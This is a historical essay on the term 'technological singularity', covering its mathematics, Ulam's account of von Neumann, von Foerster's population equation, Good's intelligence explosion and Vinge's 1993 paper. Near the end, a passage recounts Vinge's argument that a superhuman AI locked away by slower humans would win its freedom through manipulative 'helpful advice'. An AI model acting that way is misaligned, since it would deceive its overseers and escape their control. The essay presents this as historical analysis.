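# The term "technological singularity": its origin, and how Kurzweil's forecasts of brain uploading and enhancement became attached to it

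## What the word "singularity" means, and the claims now joined under it

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change transforms human life beyond recognition or prediction. Most people who expect one think that machines more intelligent than humans will cause it, but they disagree about the mechanism, the date and what will happen to people afterwards. Some also expect people to copy their minds into computers or build computing into their brains. The word comes from mathematics, where it has an exact meaning.

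Four people recur in the history of the term "singularity". John von Neumann (1903–1957), a mathematician born in Budapest, created game theory and did early work on electronic computing. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician, was his friend for 25 years. The history usually starts with a conversation between them that Ulam recalled after von Neumann's death, in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, tied the word to the creation of minds greater than human. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, popularized the term in 2005. He described the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence and predicted it for 2045.

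### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or loses the regular behaviour it has elsewhere. A simple example is 1/x, which has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. As x approaches zero from the positive side, 1/x grows without limit, equalling 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. From the negative side, it falls without limit. The function behaves regularly everywhere except at zero.

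Mathematicians reserve the phrase "essential singularity", which Ulam used in his report, for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The function e^(1/x) has one at x = 0. It grows without bound as x approaches 0 from above and shrinks towards 0 as x approaches from below.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for the centre of a black hole, where the equations of general relativity give infinite values and no longer describe what happens. They often take such a point as a sign that the theory doesn't apply there and that some process missing from the equations must take over.

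### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

When a quantity grows over time, the formula for it may or may not contain a singularity. That depends on how strongly its size feeds back into its growth. Suppose that x grows in proportion to itself:

dx/dt = kx

The solution is x = x0·e^(kt), where x0 is the starting size. This is exponential growth, like that of money at compound interest. Every doubling takes the same time. The value of x becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

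Now suppose that x grows in proportion to its own square:

dx/dt = kx²

When x doubles, it grows four times as fast. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x0 − 1/x = kt, which rearranges to

x = x0/(1 − k·x0·t)

The denominator of that fraction falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(k·x0). As t approaches that date, x grows without limit, as the reciprocal of a number does when the number approaches zero. This is hyperbolic growth. With x0 = 1, k = 0.05 and time in years, the two laws compare as follows.

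| Year | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 20 | 2.7 | no value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 13.9 years indefinitely. The hyperbolic one takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, and infinitely many such doublings fit into twenty years. After that, the formula gives meaningless values, such as −20 at year 21. But the curves are close together for the first ten years, so it would be hard to tell from rough data for that period alone which law the quantity was following.

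Exponential growth stays finite at every date, though popular writing about the singularity often treats it as if it became infinite. An exponential curve also has no special date at which it turns upward, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical axis is stretched.

Growth can also be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the claim that evolution and technology advance exponentially, with each stage speeding the next. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that it includes a second level, at which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. Such growth is still finite at every date. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), x reaches infinity at a finite date if it increases at a rate proportional to any fixed power of x above 1. If the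 rate is proportional to x·log(x), which also rises faster than x, then x grows as an exponential of an exponential and stays finite at every date.

World population once fitted a hyperbolic law rather well. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted 24 estimates of past population and found growth almost exactly proportional to the square of population, the same law as in the table. Heinz von Foerster did not expect population to become infinite, as Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* made clear when the paper came out. The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday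 for November 13, 2026*, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The equation nonetheless gave fairly accurate projections until about 1993. Under a squared law, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves, so 3 billion people in 1960 implies 6 billion in 1993, 12 billion around 2010 and 24 billion around 2018. The date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation had fit two millennia of data well, but it failed once people's behaviour changed, and any dated forecast that extends a curve can fail in the same way.

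Sandberg lists "infinite progress" among the meanings people have given to "technological singularity", but says that few if any find it plausible. Physics appears to rule it out. By one standard bound, a system of one kilogram and one metre can hold no more than on the order of 10^43 bits of information. Sandberg complains that critics have used this point to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. His complaint is fair, because a hyperbolic model can describe a real process for a long time and fail only near the end, much as the population equation did, and all the change that matters might happen before it fails. The word "singularity" is therefore a metaphor, and the claims people make with it need their own evidence.

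### Five claims under one word

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a strict sense of the term, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity, from a loose sense, in which ever faster technical change has unpredictable consequences. Between them Chalmers puts what he considers the core sense, a process in which intelligent machines design more intelligent machines. Sandberg's survey has nine meanings. For tracing how ideas became attached to the word, it is more useful to separate the claims that people make with it:

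- Technical change is accelerating.
- Machines will surpass people in intelligence.
- Such machines will improve themselves, or design better successors.
- People cannot foresee the outcome.
- People will upload or enhance themselves.

Acceleration concerns only the pace of change. The modest claim is that technology changes faster now than it did 500 years ago, and changed faster then than 5,000 years ago. A bolder claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions. Either claim could be true in a world without thinking machines.

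The claim that machines will surpass people relies on two terms. Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work a person can do; Chalmers sets the bar at the intelligence of an average human. Superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds, and Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. Machines could surpass people without their progress accelerating. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from a very low start. Observers notice little for a long time because they are poor at distinguishing levels of ability below their own. When machine intelligence then passes through the narrow human range, it appears to leap suddenly, even though its rate of progress hasn't changed.

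Self-improvement adds a feedback loop. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines become faster but not more intelligent. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years, just as they fit into twenty years in the hyperbolic example.

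*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a true singularity requires the design cycle to shrink towards nothing. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain on each round. Designing and building a machine presumably always takes some minimum time, so this presumably rules out a true singularity, though not a steep and prolonged rise.

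The fourth claim, the prediction limit, is that people cannot foresee the outcome, because human models of the future stop being useful once minds greater than human are at work. Its best-known source is Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, illustrated it with the chess computer Deep Blue. To know where Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at its level.

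Yudkowsky also pointed out that some of these claims conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. A forecaster who extends it past the arrival of superhuman machines to describe the world of 2099 contradicts the claim that we can't predict what happens after that point. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take it over, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. In their modest forms the claims are compatible, since change can be accelerating and superhuman minds can also make the future strange. They conflict when one author both gives a timetable for the future and calls it unknowable.

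Uploading and enhancement concern what people will do to themselves. Enhancement means raising human abilities with implants, drugs, genetic changes or devices, while keeping a living brain. Vinge calls the mental part "intelligence amplification". Uploading means copying a particular person's mind into a computer by scanning and simulating the brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) also describes a gradual route, in which artificial parts replace the brain piece by piece until nothing biological remains. This route would begin as something like enhancement and end in something like an upload.

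Uploading depends on brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, requiring an emulation to produce the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

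Emulation and uploading are easily confused, but emulating a brain does not necessarily upload a person. Nobody is uploaded when the emulated brain is a mouse's, or a human brain put together from many donors. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their review, though someone considering being uploaded would ask about these first. Chalmers uses emulation in an argument about machines, reasoning that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. A writer can therefore discuss copying brains under the heading of the singularity without promising readers that they could be uploaded.

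None of Sandberg's nine meanings is that people will upload or enhance themselves. Yudkowsky, who sorted the ideas into three schools, mentions links between brains and computers, but only as one way of reaching greater intelligence. None of the other four claims implies uploading or enhancement. Machines could far surpass people whose brains stay as they are now, and implants could spread through a century of slow progress. Someone had to join these claims, so the historical questions are who did so, when, and with what argument.

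## Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam reported it in 1958

Ulam described his conversation with von Neumann in a single sentence of the obituary, which the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published in May 1958. He wrote that they discussed the "ever accelerating" advance of technology and "changes in the mode of human life". These gave the impression of nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

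Ulam summarized the conversation about the singularity in his own words, without quotation marks. In the sentence before, he quoted von Neumann directly, on the fear that society may come to value abstract science less and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He doesn't say which speaker compared the change to an essential singularity. Ulam was a mathematician too, and the phrase could be his, either from the conversation or from when he wrote it up.

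Acceleration is the only one of the five claims people now make with the word "singularity" that the sentence clearly contains. Ulam comes close to claiming a limit on prediction, but he writes that human affairs could not continue in their familiar form, not that nobody could foresee what would replace them. He gives no date and no cause beyond technology in general. He doesn't mention uploading or enhancement, unless one stretches "changes in the mode of human life" to cover them.

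The remark doesn't mention intelligent machines either, although von Neumann knew as much about computers as anyone alive. Three pages later, Ulam describes von Neumann's work on electronic computing, his unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system, but doesn't connect them to the singularity. Ulam's silence is weak evidence that von Neumann wasn't thinking of machines, especially in an obituary. But Vinge, who had good reason to want von Neumann as a forerunner, also concluded in 1993 that he had been thinking of ordinary progress.

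Von Neumann's remark about an essential singularity can also be read as ironic. In the next paragraph, Ulam describes von Neumann's sense of humour and recalls that he liked to make ironic comments on history and society in a mathematician's language. Ulam doesn't offer the singularity remark as an example, so this reading is a guess.

### When Ulam wrote the sentence

On 30 December 1957 Ulam sent a first draft of the article to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had become a professor in 1933 (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Ulam said he had written it in haste to meet a deadline and asked what to omit or add. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change a word. The journal's editors received the article on 8 February 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann's death.

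The singularity sentence is already in the draft exactly as the journal printed it, though Ulam revised the text around it. For instance, he added a story about von Neumann's knowledge of Civil War battlefields and replaced "divination" with "intuition" in a remark about how mathematicians find new truths.

The date of the conversation is much less certain. Neither the draft nor the printed article gives a year. Ulam writes of 25 years of acquaintance and friendship, so it could have happened any time from the early 1930s to the beginning of 1957, though talk of ever accelerating technology would suit the years after the atomic bomb. Ulam was writing from memory, at least ten months and possibly many years after the conversation.

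### What a mathematician would hear in "essential singularity"

Ulam's readers would have recognized "singularity" as a technical term from the study of complex numbers. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and mathematicians picture it as a point on a plane. One can therefore approach zero from any direction on the plane, not only from the left or right as on the ordinary number line.

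The function 1/z, where z is a complex number, grows without limit as z approaches zero from any direction. Mathematicians call such a point a pole, and it is a fairly mild kind of singularity. Multiplying the function by z gives 1, and the trouble disappears. The function e^(1/z) can't be repaired in this way. Written as a series, it is

e^(1/z) = 1 + 1/z + 1/(2z²) + 1/(6z³) + …

Multiplying by any power of z removes z from the denominators of only finitely many terms. Infinitely many terms still have z in the denominator, so the singularity at zero is essential.

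Near an essential singularity, a function takes practically every value there is. Suppose one wants e^(1/z) to equal 5. Adding 2πi to an exponent leaves the exponential unchanged, so the equation has a solution for every whole number n:

z = 1/(ln 5 + 2πni)

With n = 1 the solution lies about 0.15 from zero, and with n = 100 about 0.0016. Larger values of n give solutions as close to zero as one likes. The same calculation works for any number in place of 5 except zero. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that a function with an essential singularity takes every complex value, with at most one exception, infinitely often inside any circle around that point, however small.

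If Ulam or von Neumann meant "essential" in its mathematical sense, the metaphor describes a history that approaches no definite state. Infinite progress would correspond to a pole, a different kind of singularity. This is an inference, because Ulam never explains the metaphor, and either man might have said "essential" merely for emphasis.

On the next page Ulam uses a second term from the same branch of mathematics. Von Neumann knew ancient history in extraordinary detail, and this knowledge shaped his view of the future, Ulam writes, by "a sort of analytic continuation". (The draft has "analytic prolongation", which means the same.) Analytic continuation is a way of extending a function beyond the region where one first knows it. Take the series

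1 + z + z² + z³ + …

The series 1 + z + z² + … has a finite sum only when z is less than 1 away from zero, and that sum is 1/(1 − z). But the fraction has a value everywhere except at z = 1. At z = −3, the series becomes 1 − 3 + 9 − 27 + … and has no finite sum, while the fraction equals 1/4. An analytic function is one that a power series can represent around each point. No other analytic function agrees with the series near zero and is defined at the same points as the fraction, so the function's values in one small region determine the rest.

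Applied to history, this would mean that someone who knew the past well enough could extend it into the future. A singularity in between would stop the extension, because a forecaster can only move along a line of time and can't go around it, as a mathematician often can on the complex plane. Together, Ulam's two metaphors imply that von Neumann's method of forecasting would fail at the singularity, which would bring the remark closer to the prediction limit. But Ulam uses them in separate paragraphs and doesn't connect them.

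Von Neumann liked to calculate his prospects. As a young lecturer in Germany, he reckoned that about 40 people at his level were competing for three professorships expected within three years. He also felt that coming political events would make intellectual work very difficult. Ulam found most of his guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War "amazingly correct". After the war, however, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and it did not. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of the causes of events, possibly because of game theory.

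### The dangers von Neumann described in 1955

Von Neumann set out his fears about accelerating technology in *Can we survive technology*, a June 1955 *Fortune* article that Ulam listed in the obituary's bibliography. *Fortune* had asked prominent people to imagine the next 25 years for a series called "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980". Most contributors were optimistic, according to The Free Press, but von Neumann (1955) described a "rapidly maturing crisis".

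He traced it to the size of the Earth. Since the eighteenth century, industry had supplied more energy, easier control and faster communication. People mostly used these to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things faster, because human reaction times and habits limited their speed. States, economies and armies therefore grew to cover larger areas. This expansion absorbed the tensions that technology created while there was still room for it, but he thought that by 1955 the room was running out.

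This first became clear in war, where by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to stand alone as military units. Nuclear weapons completed the process, since a small invention might now decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Von Neumann wrote that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900. He thought such conditions would have led to war in any earlier century, but considered it presumptuous to say whether they would before 1980.

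*Can We Survive Technology?* covers not only weapons but also nuclear power, automation and deliberate control of the climate, which von Neumann expected to be both useful and a cause of instability and conflict. In a passage that the Institute for Advanced Study later reprinted in *Of Historical Note*, he observed that even smaller technological changes had profoundly transformed political and social relationships. He did not want to hold technology back. In the lines excerpted as *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, the only safeguard he could see was a long series of small, correct decisions, made day by day or year by year.

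In both the article and Ulam's sentence, technology accelerates towards a limit and the old arrangements cannot continue. Von Neumann also wrote that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, or what would follow it. If his conversation with Ulam was about the same crisis, the singularity they discussed was political, and nuclear war was its most pressing danger. Nothing in the obituary confirms that. Still, the article is the best available evidence of what von Neumann meant by accelerating technology, and in it he wrote as though human beings would continue to set its pace.

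### A literal singularity, dated 13 November 2026

Two years after the obituary, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published their population equation, and they too wrote of a "singularity" in the human future. They meant it literally. With N for the number of people and t for the year, their formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026. Rounding the exponent to 1 makes the population multiplied by the number of years remaining until then always equal 179 billion. With that rounding, the singularity is a pole, not an essential singularity in the mathematical sense.

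The formula assumes that people cooperate in a way that makes the growth rate per person rise with the population. This feedback produces hyperbolic growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a two-person game against nature, and that a larger coalition plays better. Biologists usually suppose that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. The fitted curve missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent on average. The group also calculated that Charlemagne, with the figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

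For a while, population grew faster than the equation predicted. The equation gives about 4.7 billion people for the middle of 1987, when the actual number was about 5 billion. That September, Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Growth later fell behind the equation, which gives about two trillion people a month before the predicted date of November 13, 2026. At that point, DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that demographers in dozens of countries were worrying about falling birth rates. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

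Von Foerster and his colleagues ended their paper by discussing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady. They calculated that it would have to reduce the average family to slightly more than two children, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult. Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, writes that he discussed the paper with von Foerster, who had intended it as a tongue-in-cheek warning to control population before the planet's limits did. In Rocha's view, the larger lesson was that a system that adapts and regulates itself can't be predicted from past data. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that most readers probably got lost in the mathematics, and that the fixed date and the talk of people being squeezed to death made the paper memorable.

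Anyone could check this singularity because it had a quantity, an equation and a date. Ulam's sentence has none of these, so no census could refute it, and later writers could attach their own causes and dates to it.

### How the summary became a quotation

Many of those writers have presented the sentence as von Neumann's own. A *Forbes* article by Rob Toews that listed famous remarks about AI credited it to von Neumann and dated it 1958. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Robert Smith pointed out that von Neumann had died in 1957 and that the words were Ulam's paraphrase.

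Ulam's sentence begins "One conversation centered on" and then describes the subject of that conversation. The *Forbes* version drops those four words and the "which" in the middle, and changes "gives" to "give". These small edits leave a complete sentence in which von Neumann appears to announce that a singularity is approaching. Kurzweil's quotation is shorter still. A reader who sees only the edited version can't tell that the year is when an obituary was published, or that "essential singularity" may have been Ulam's phrase.

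## Good, Vinge and the naming of the "technological singularity", 1965 to 1993

I. J. Good published his argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, seven years after Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Good argued that machines will surpass people and will then design better machines, two claims that Ulam's sentence lacks. Good did not use the word "singularity". Vinge applied the word to the idea in the early 1980s, and by 1993 his writing about the singularity also covered enhanced brains and immortality.

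### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good based the paper on talks he had given in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the published version in May 1964. The central passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, is only a few sentences long. It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
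2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition implies only that the machine could design better machines than people can. To conclude that it could improve on itself, one must also assume that people designed it. If it is the best machine people have designed, and it is a better designer than they are, it can presumably design a better one. But Good compares the machine with individual people, and thousands of engineers contribute to a modern computer. A machine might be a better designer than each of them and still be a worse one than the industry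 that built it.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is one unit better on some scale, the successor's design improves on it by half a unit, and the next by a quarter. If the gains keep halving, improvement never stops, but the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion requires better designers to find new gains fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them.

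Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he had considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". If it did, machines would still translate languages, search for information and write music and poetry, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope of an explosion in science and art would then be "specially bred men and women". Good therefore saw raising human intelligence through biology as a fallback, but he thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. An editor of the book added a note that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a long time.

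Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which doesn't require infinite growth. He thought the main problem in getting the first machine would be to build one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but one with the intelligence of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. By the time of the 1965 paper, he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

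Good wanted the machine itself to explain how to control it, so it would have to be docile before anyone knew how to ensure that. He had already seen this difficulty in a 1959 research report for IBM, where he wrote that an explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1962 he worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. These concerns did not make him want to delay, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

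Quotations of the passage sometimes omit the condition. The version at organism.earth, for example, has a full stop after "need ever make".

Good also came close to the idea of a limit on prediction. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and asked "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He wrote that the explosion would transform society in "an unimaginable way". But he did not develop these remarks into an argument that forecasting must fail. He also found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made his point about the last invention.

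### The 1982 panel, the *Omni* column and a novel

Vinge was writing science fiction about enhanced minds in the 1960s, before he used the word "singularity". The first story he sold was about intelligence amplification, as he told *Wired* in an interview reposted as *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012). He thought he had first used the term in 1982, on a panel at an AI conference with the researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. He told the audience that human-level AI would shake the world, and that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be fundamentally unintelligible. The comparison with a black hole came to him, probably while he was speaking. He said the term was his only new contribution, because ideas about superhuman machines went back at least to the 1950s.

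In a 2008 interview printed in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said the conference was at Carnegie Mellon University. It was probably the national conference of the AAAI, the American association for AI research, which was held there and at the University of Pittsburgh on 18–20 August 1982. At the conference Vinge met the roboticist Hans Moravec, who agreed with everything except the word "singularity". Moravec thought that people who took part in the change would find it smooth and intelligible.

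Vinge used a thought experiment to explain what he meant by "unintelligible". If a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. People can understand the unexpected consequences of ordinary inventions once they happen. Vinge expected superhuman minds to leave people in the goldfish's position, unable to forecast events or to understand them afterwards.

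Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the main passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then have reached "a kind of singularity", as impossible to see into as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He believed this already haunted some science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, a writer needed to put a nuclear war in between. Nuclear war, which von Neumann had feared as a likely result of accelerating technology, gave novelists a convenient way to slow technology down.

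The column treats the physics loosely. A black hole's singularity is hidden by the event horizon, the surface from within which no light escapes, but Vinge's point was only that it is hidden. In 2012 he explained that only a few types of information can come out of a black hole. Under general relativity, an outside observer can measure its mass, electric charge and spin, whatever fell in. In Vinge's comparison, the observer can see that something is there but can learn almost nothing about it.

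In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge wrote about the singularity without describing it. His characters pass through the crucial period inside force fields where time stands still. When they come out, the rest of humanity has disappeared, and they argue about what happened. Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, wrote that the idea of a singularity had "haunted" him since he read the novel. He asked Vinge for an article and wrote an introduction to it. The article, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), was a lightly revised version of a paper that Vinge had just given at a NASA symposium.

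### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

The symposium, called VISION-21, took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 under the sponsorship of NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge told it that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways this might happen:

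- Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
- Biology might improve the natural human intellect.

People are part of the superhuman mind in all of these routes except the first. Vinge saw having several routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to succeed. But he also said that every route except biology depended largely on better computer hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would block the other three.

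The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things within thirty years for the last thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created by any of the four routes before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge based his forecast on the steady improvement of hardware, and admitted that nobody knew how far it was from matching the human brain. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, a minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most participants expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which would mean that computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

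Repeated doubling covers large factors quickly, which reduces the importance of the difference. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of 1,000 in 20 years and by a factor of ten billion in about 66. Starting from 1992, these give 2012 and 2058. The second date is well outside Vinge's window, and he thought that if the largest estimate was right, there might never be a singularity. In that case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. The resulting machines would be very powerful but would never "wake up". The period might seem a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

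Vinge expected superhuman intelligence, if it arrived, to make progress much faster, partly because such minds might create still more intelligent ones in less time. He compared the change to the rise of humanity. Natural selection tests adaptations in the world over generations, whereas people can simulate the results in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still might surpass people by as much as people had surpassed other animals. Vinge thought that developments people had thought might take a million years would probably happen in the twenty-first century.

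He called this an "exponential runaway", which, like Good's explosion, doesn't have to become infinite. Vinge was more interested in how suddenly the change might come, and imagined researchers setting it off by accident while adjusting parameters. In 2008 he told Orban that he found a transition of about a hundred hours less implausible than most of his friends did, though it frightened him. His example was the Slammer computer worm, which by his recollection took about twenty minutes to reach nearly every vulnerable machine in the world. The example shows how fast a program can copy itself over a network, but not that a program could become more intelligent at that speed.

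### The prediction limit in Vinge's paper

Vinge defined the singularity as the moment when people have to give up their existing models because "a new reality rules". As evidence, he cited the experience of his fellow writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stay consistent with known science and who felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place unimaginable technology millions of years ahead, but careful extrapolation now took them to the unknowable much sooner. This shows that a group of imaginative people found the future hard to describe, but it does not show that nobody could predict anything about it.

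Vinge put the point more strongly in a *Wired* article of January 1995, saying that he used the word "singularity" because things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". A contributor to an online debate, collected as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, disagreed. The contributor wrote that even if people were to posthuman minds as ants are to people, they might still predict some of those minds' behaviour successfully, because competition and natural selection, for instance, might constrain very intelligent creatures as well as simple ones.

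In the 1993 paper, Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one but running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, speeded up enormously, would reach a single human insight after living through a thousand years. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak version, but that the strong version was the better guide to life after the singularity.

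Vinge argued that people could not safely confine a mind with even weak superhumanity. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the masters, and a decade about five minutes. Vinge argued that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom. The example depends on the masters taking the advice, and Vinge assumed they would because they had built the machine to get its help.

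The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less capable than those without them, and that competition would then favour the dangerous machines. This was his reply to Good's condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He said that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but did not "pursue its most disturbing consequences". This criticism is fair to the passage Vinge quoted, though Good had raised the possibility of extermination in 1959.

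Vinge also thought that competition would make the singularity impossible to prevent. Every advance in automation brought economic, military or even artistic advantages, so a country that forbade one would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He thought people might still choose the initial conditions, as a small nudge can start an avalanche, although it might not be clear in advance which nudge was the right one.

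### Brain links, immortality and copied selves

Vinge gave more practical detail about enhancement than about AI. He thought intelligence amplification was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman minds, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human one. He also thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed projects including chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better software for groups, and portable access to networks.

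Vinge then turned to connections with the nervous system. He wrote that even 100 bits a second, or about twelve eight-bit characters, would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate by choosing from menus. He thought surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely at this low rate, because the brain could learn to use the link. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit a second, but researchers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place "an enormous web of electrodes with exquisite precision".

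Even that would only take over an existing path into the brain. Vinge thought adding a new one would be much harder, and said that simply putting a grid of receivers into an adult brain would not work. The grid might have to be there while the brain was forming, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos. He expected no success in the first years, but thought the experiments might eventually produce animals with extra senses and interesting intellectual abilities.

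Vinge had hoped that enhancing humans would be safer than building AI, since people would take part in it, but he ended up unsure. He wrote that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and that humans had evolved over millions of years to see each other as rivals. He thought a mind built from scratch might therefore be kinder than an enhanced human mind built on "fang and talon".

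In the final part of the paper, Vinge asked what people would want if they could have the singularity on their own terms. He suggested that they would want to become their own successors, and could then live as long as they could make the universe last. But he wrote that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, and after a few thousand years would resemble a "repeating tape loop". An immortal mind would have to keep growing, and might eventually feel little in common with the person it had once been.

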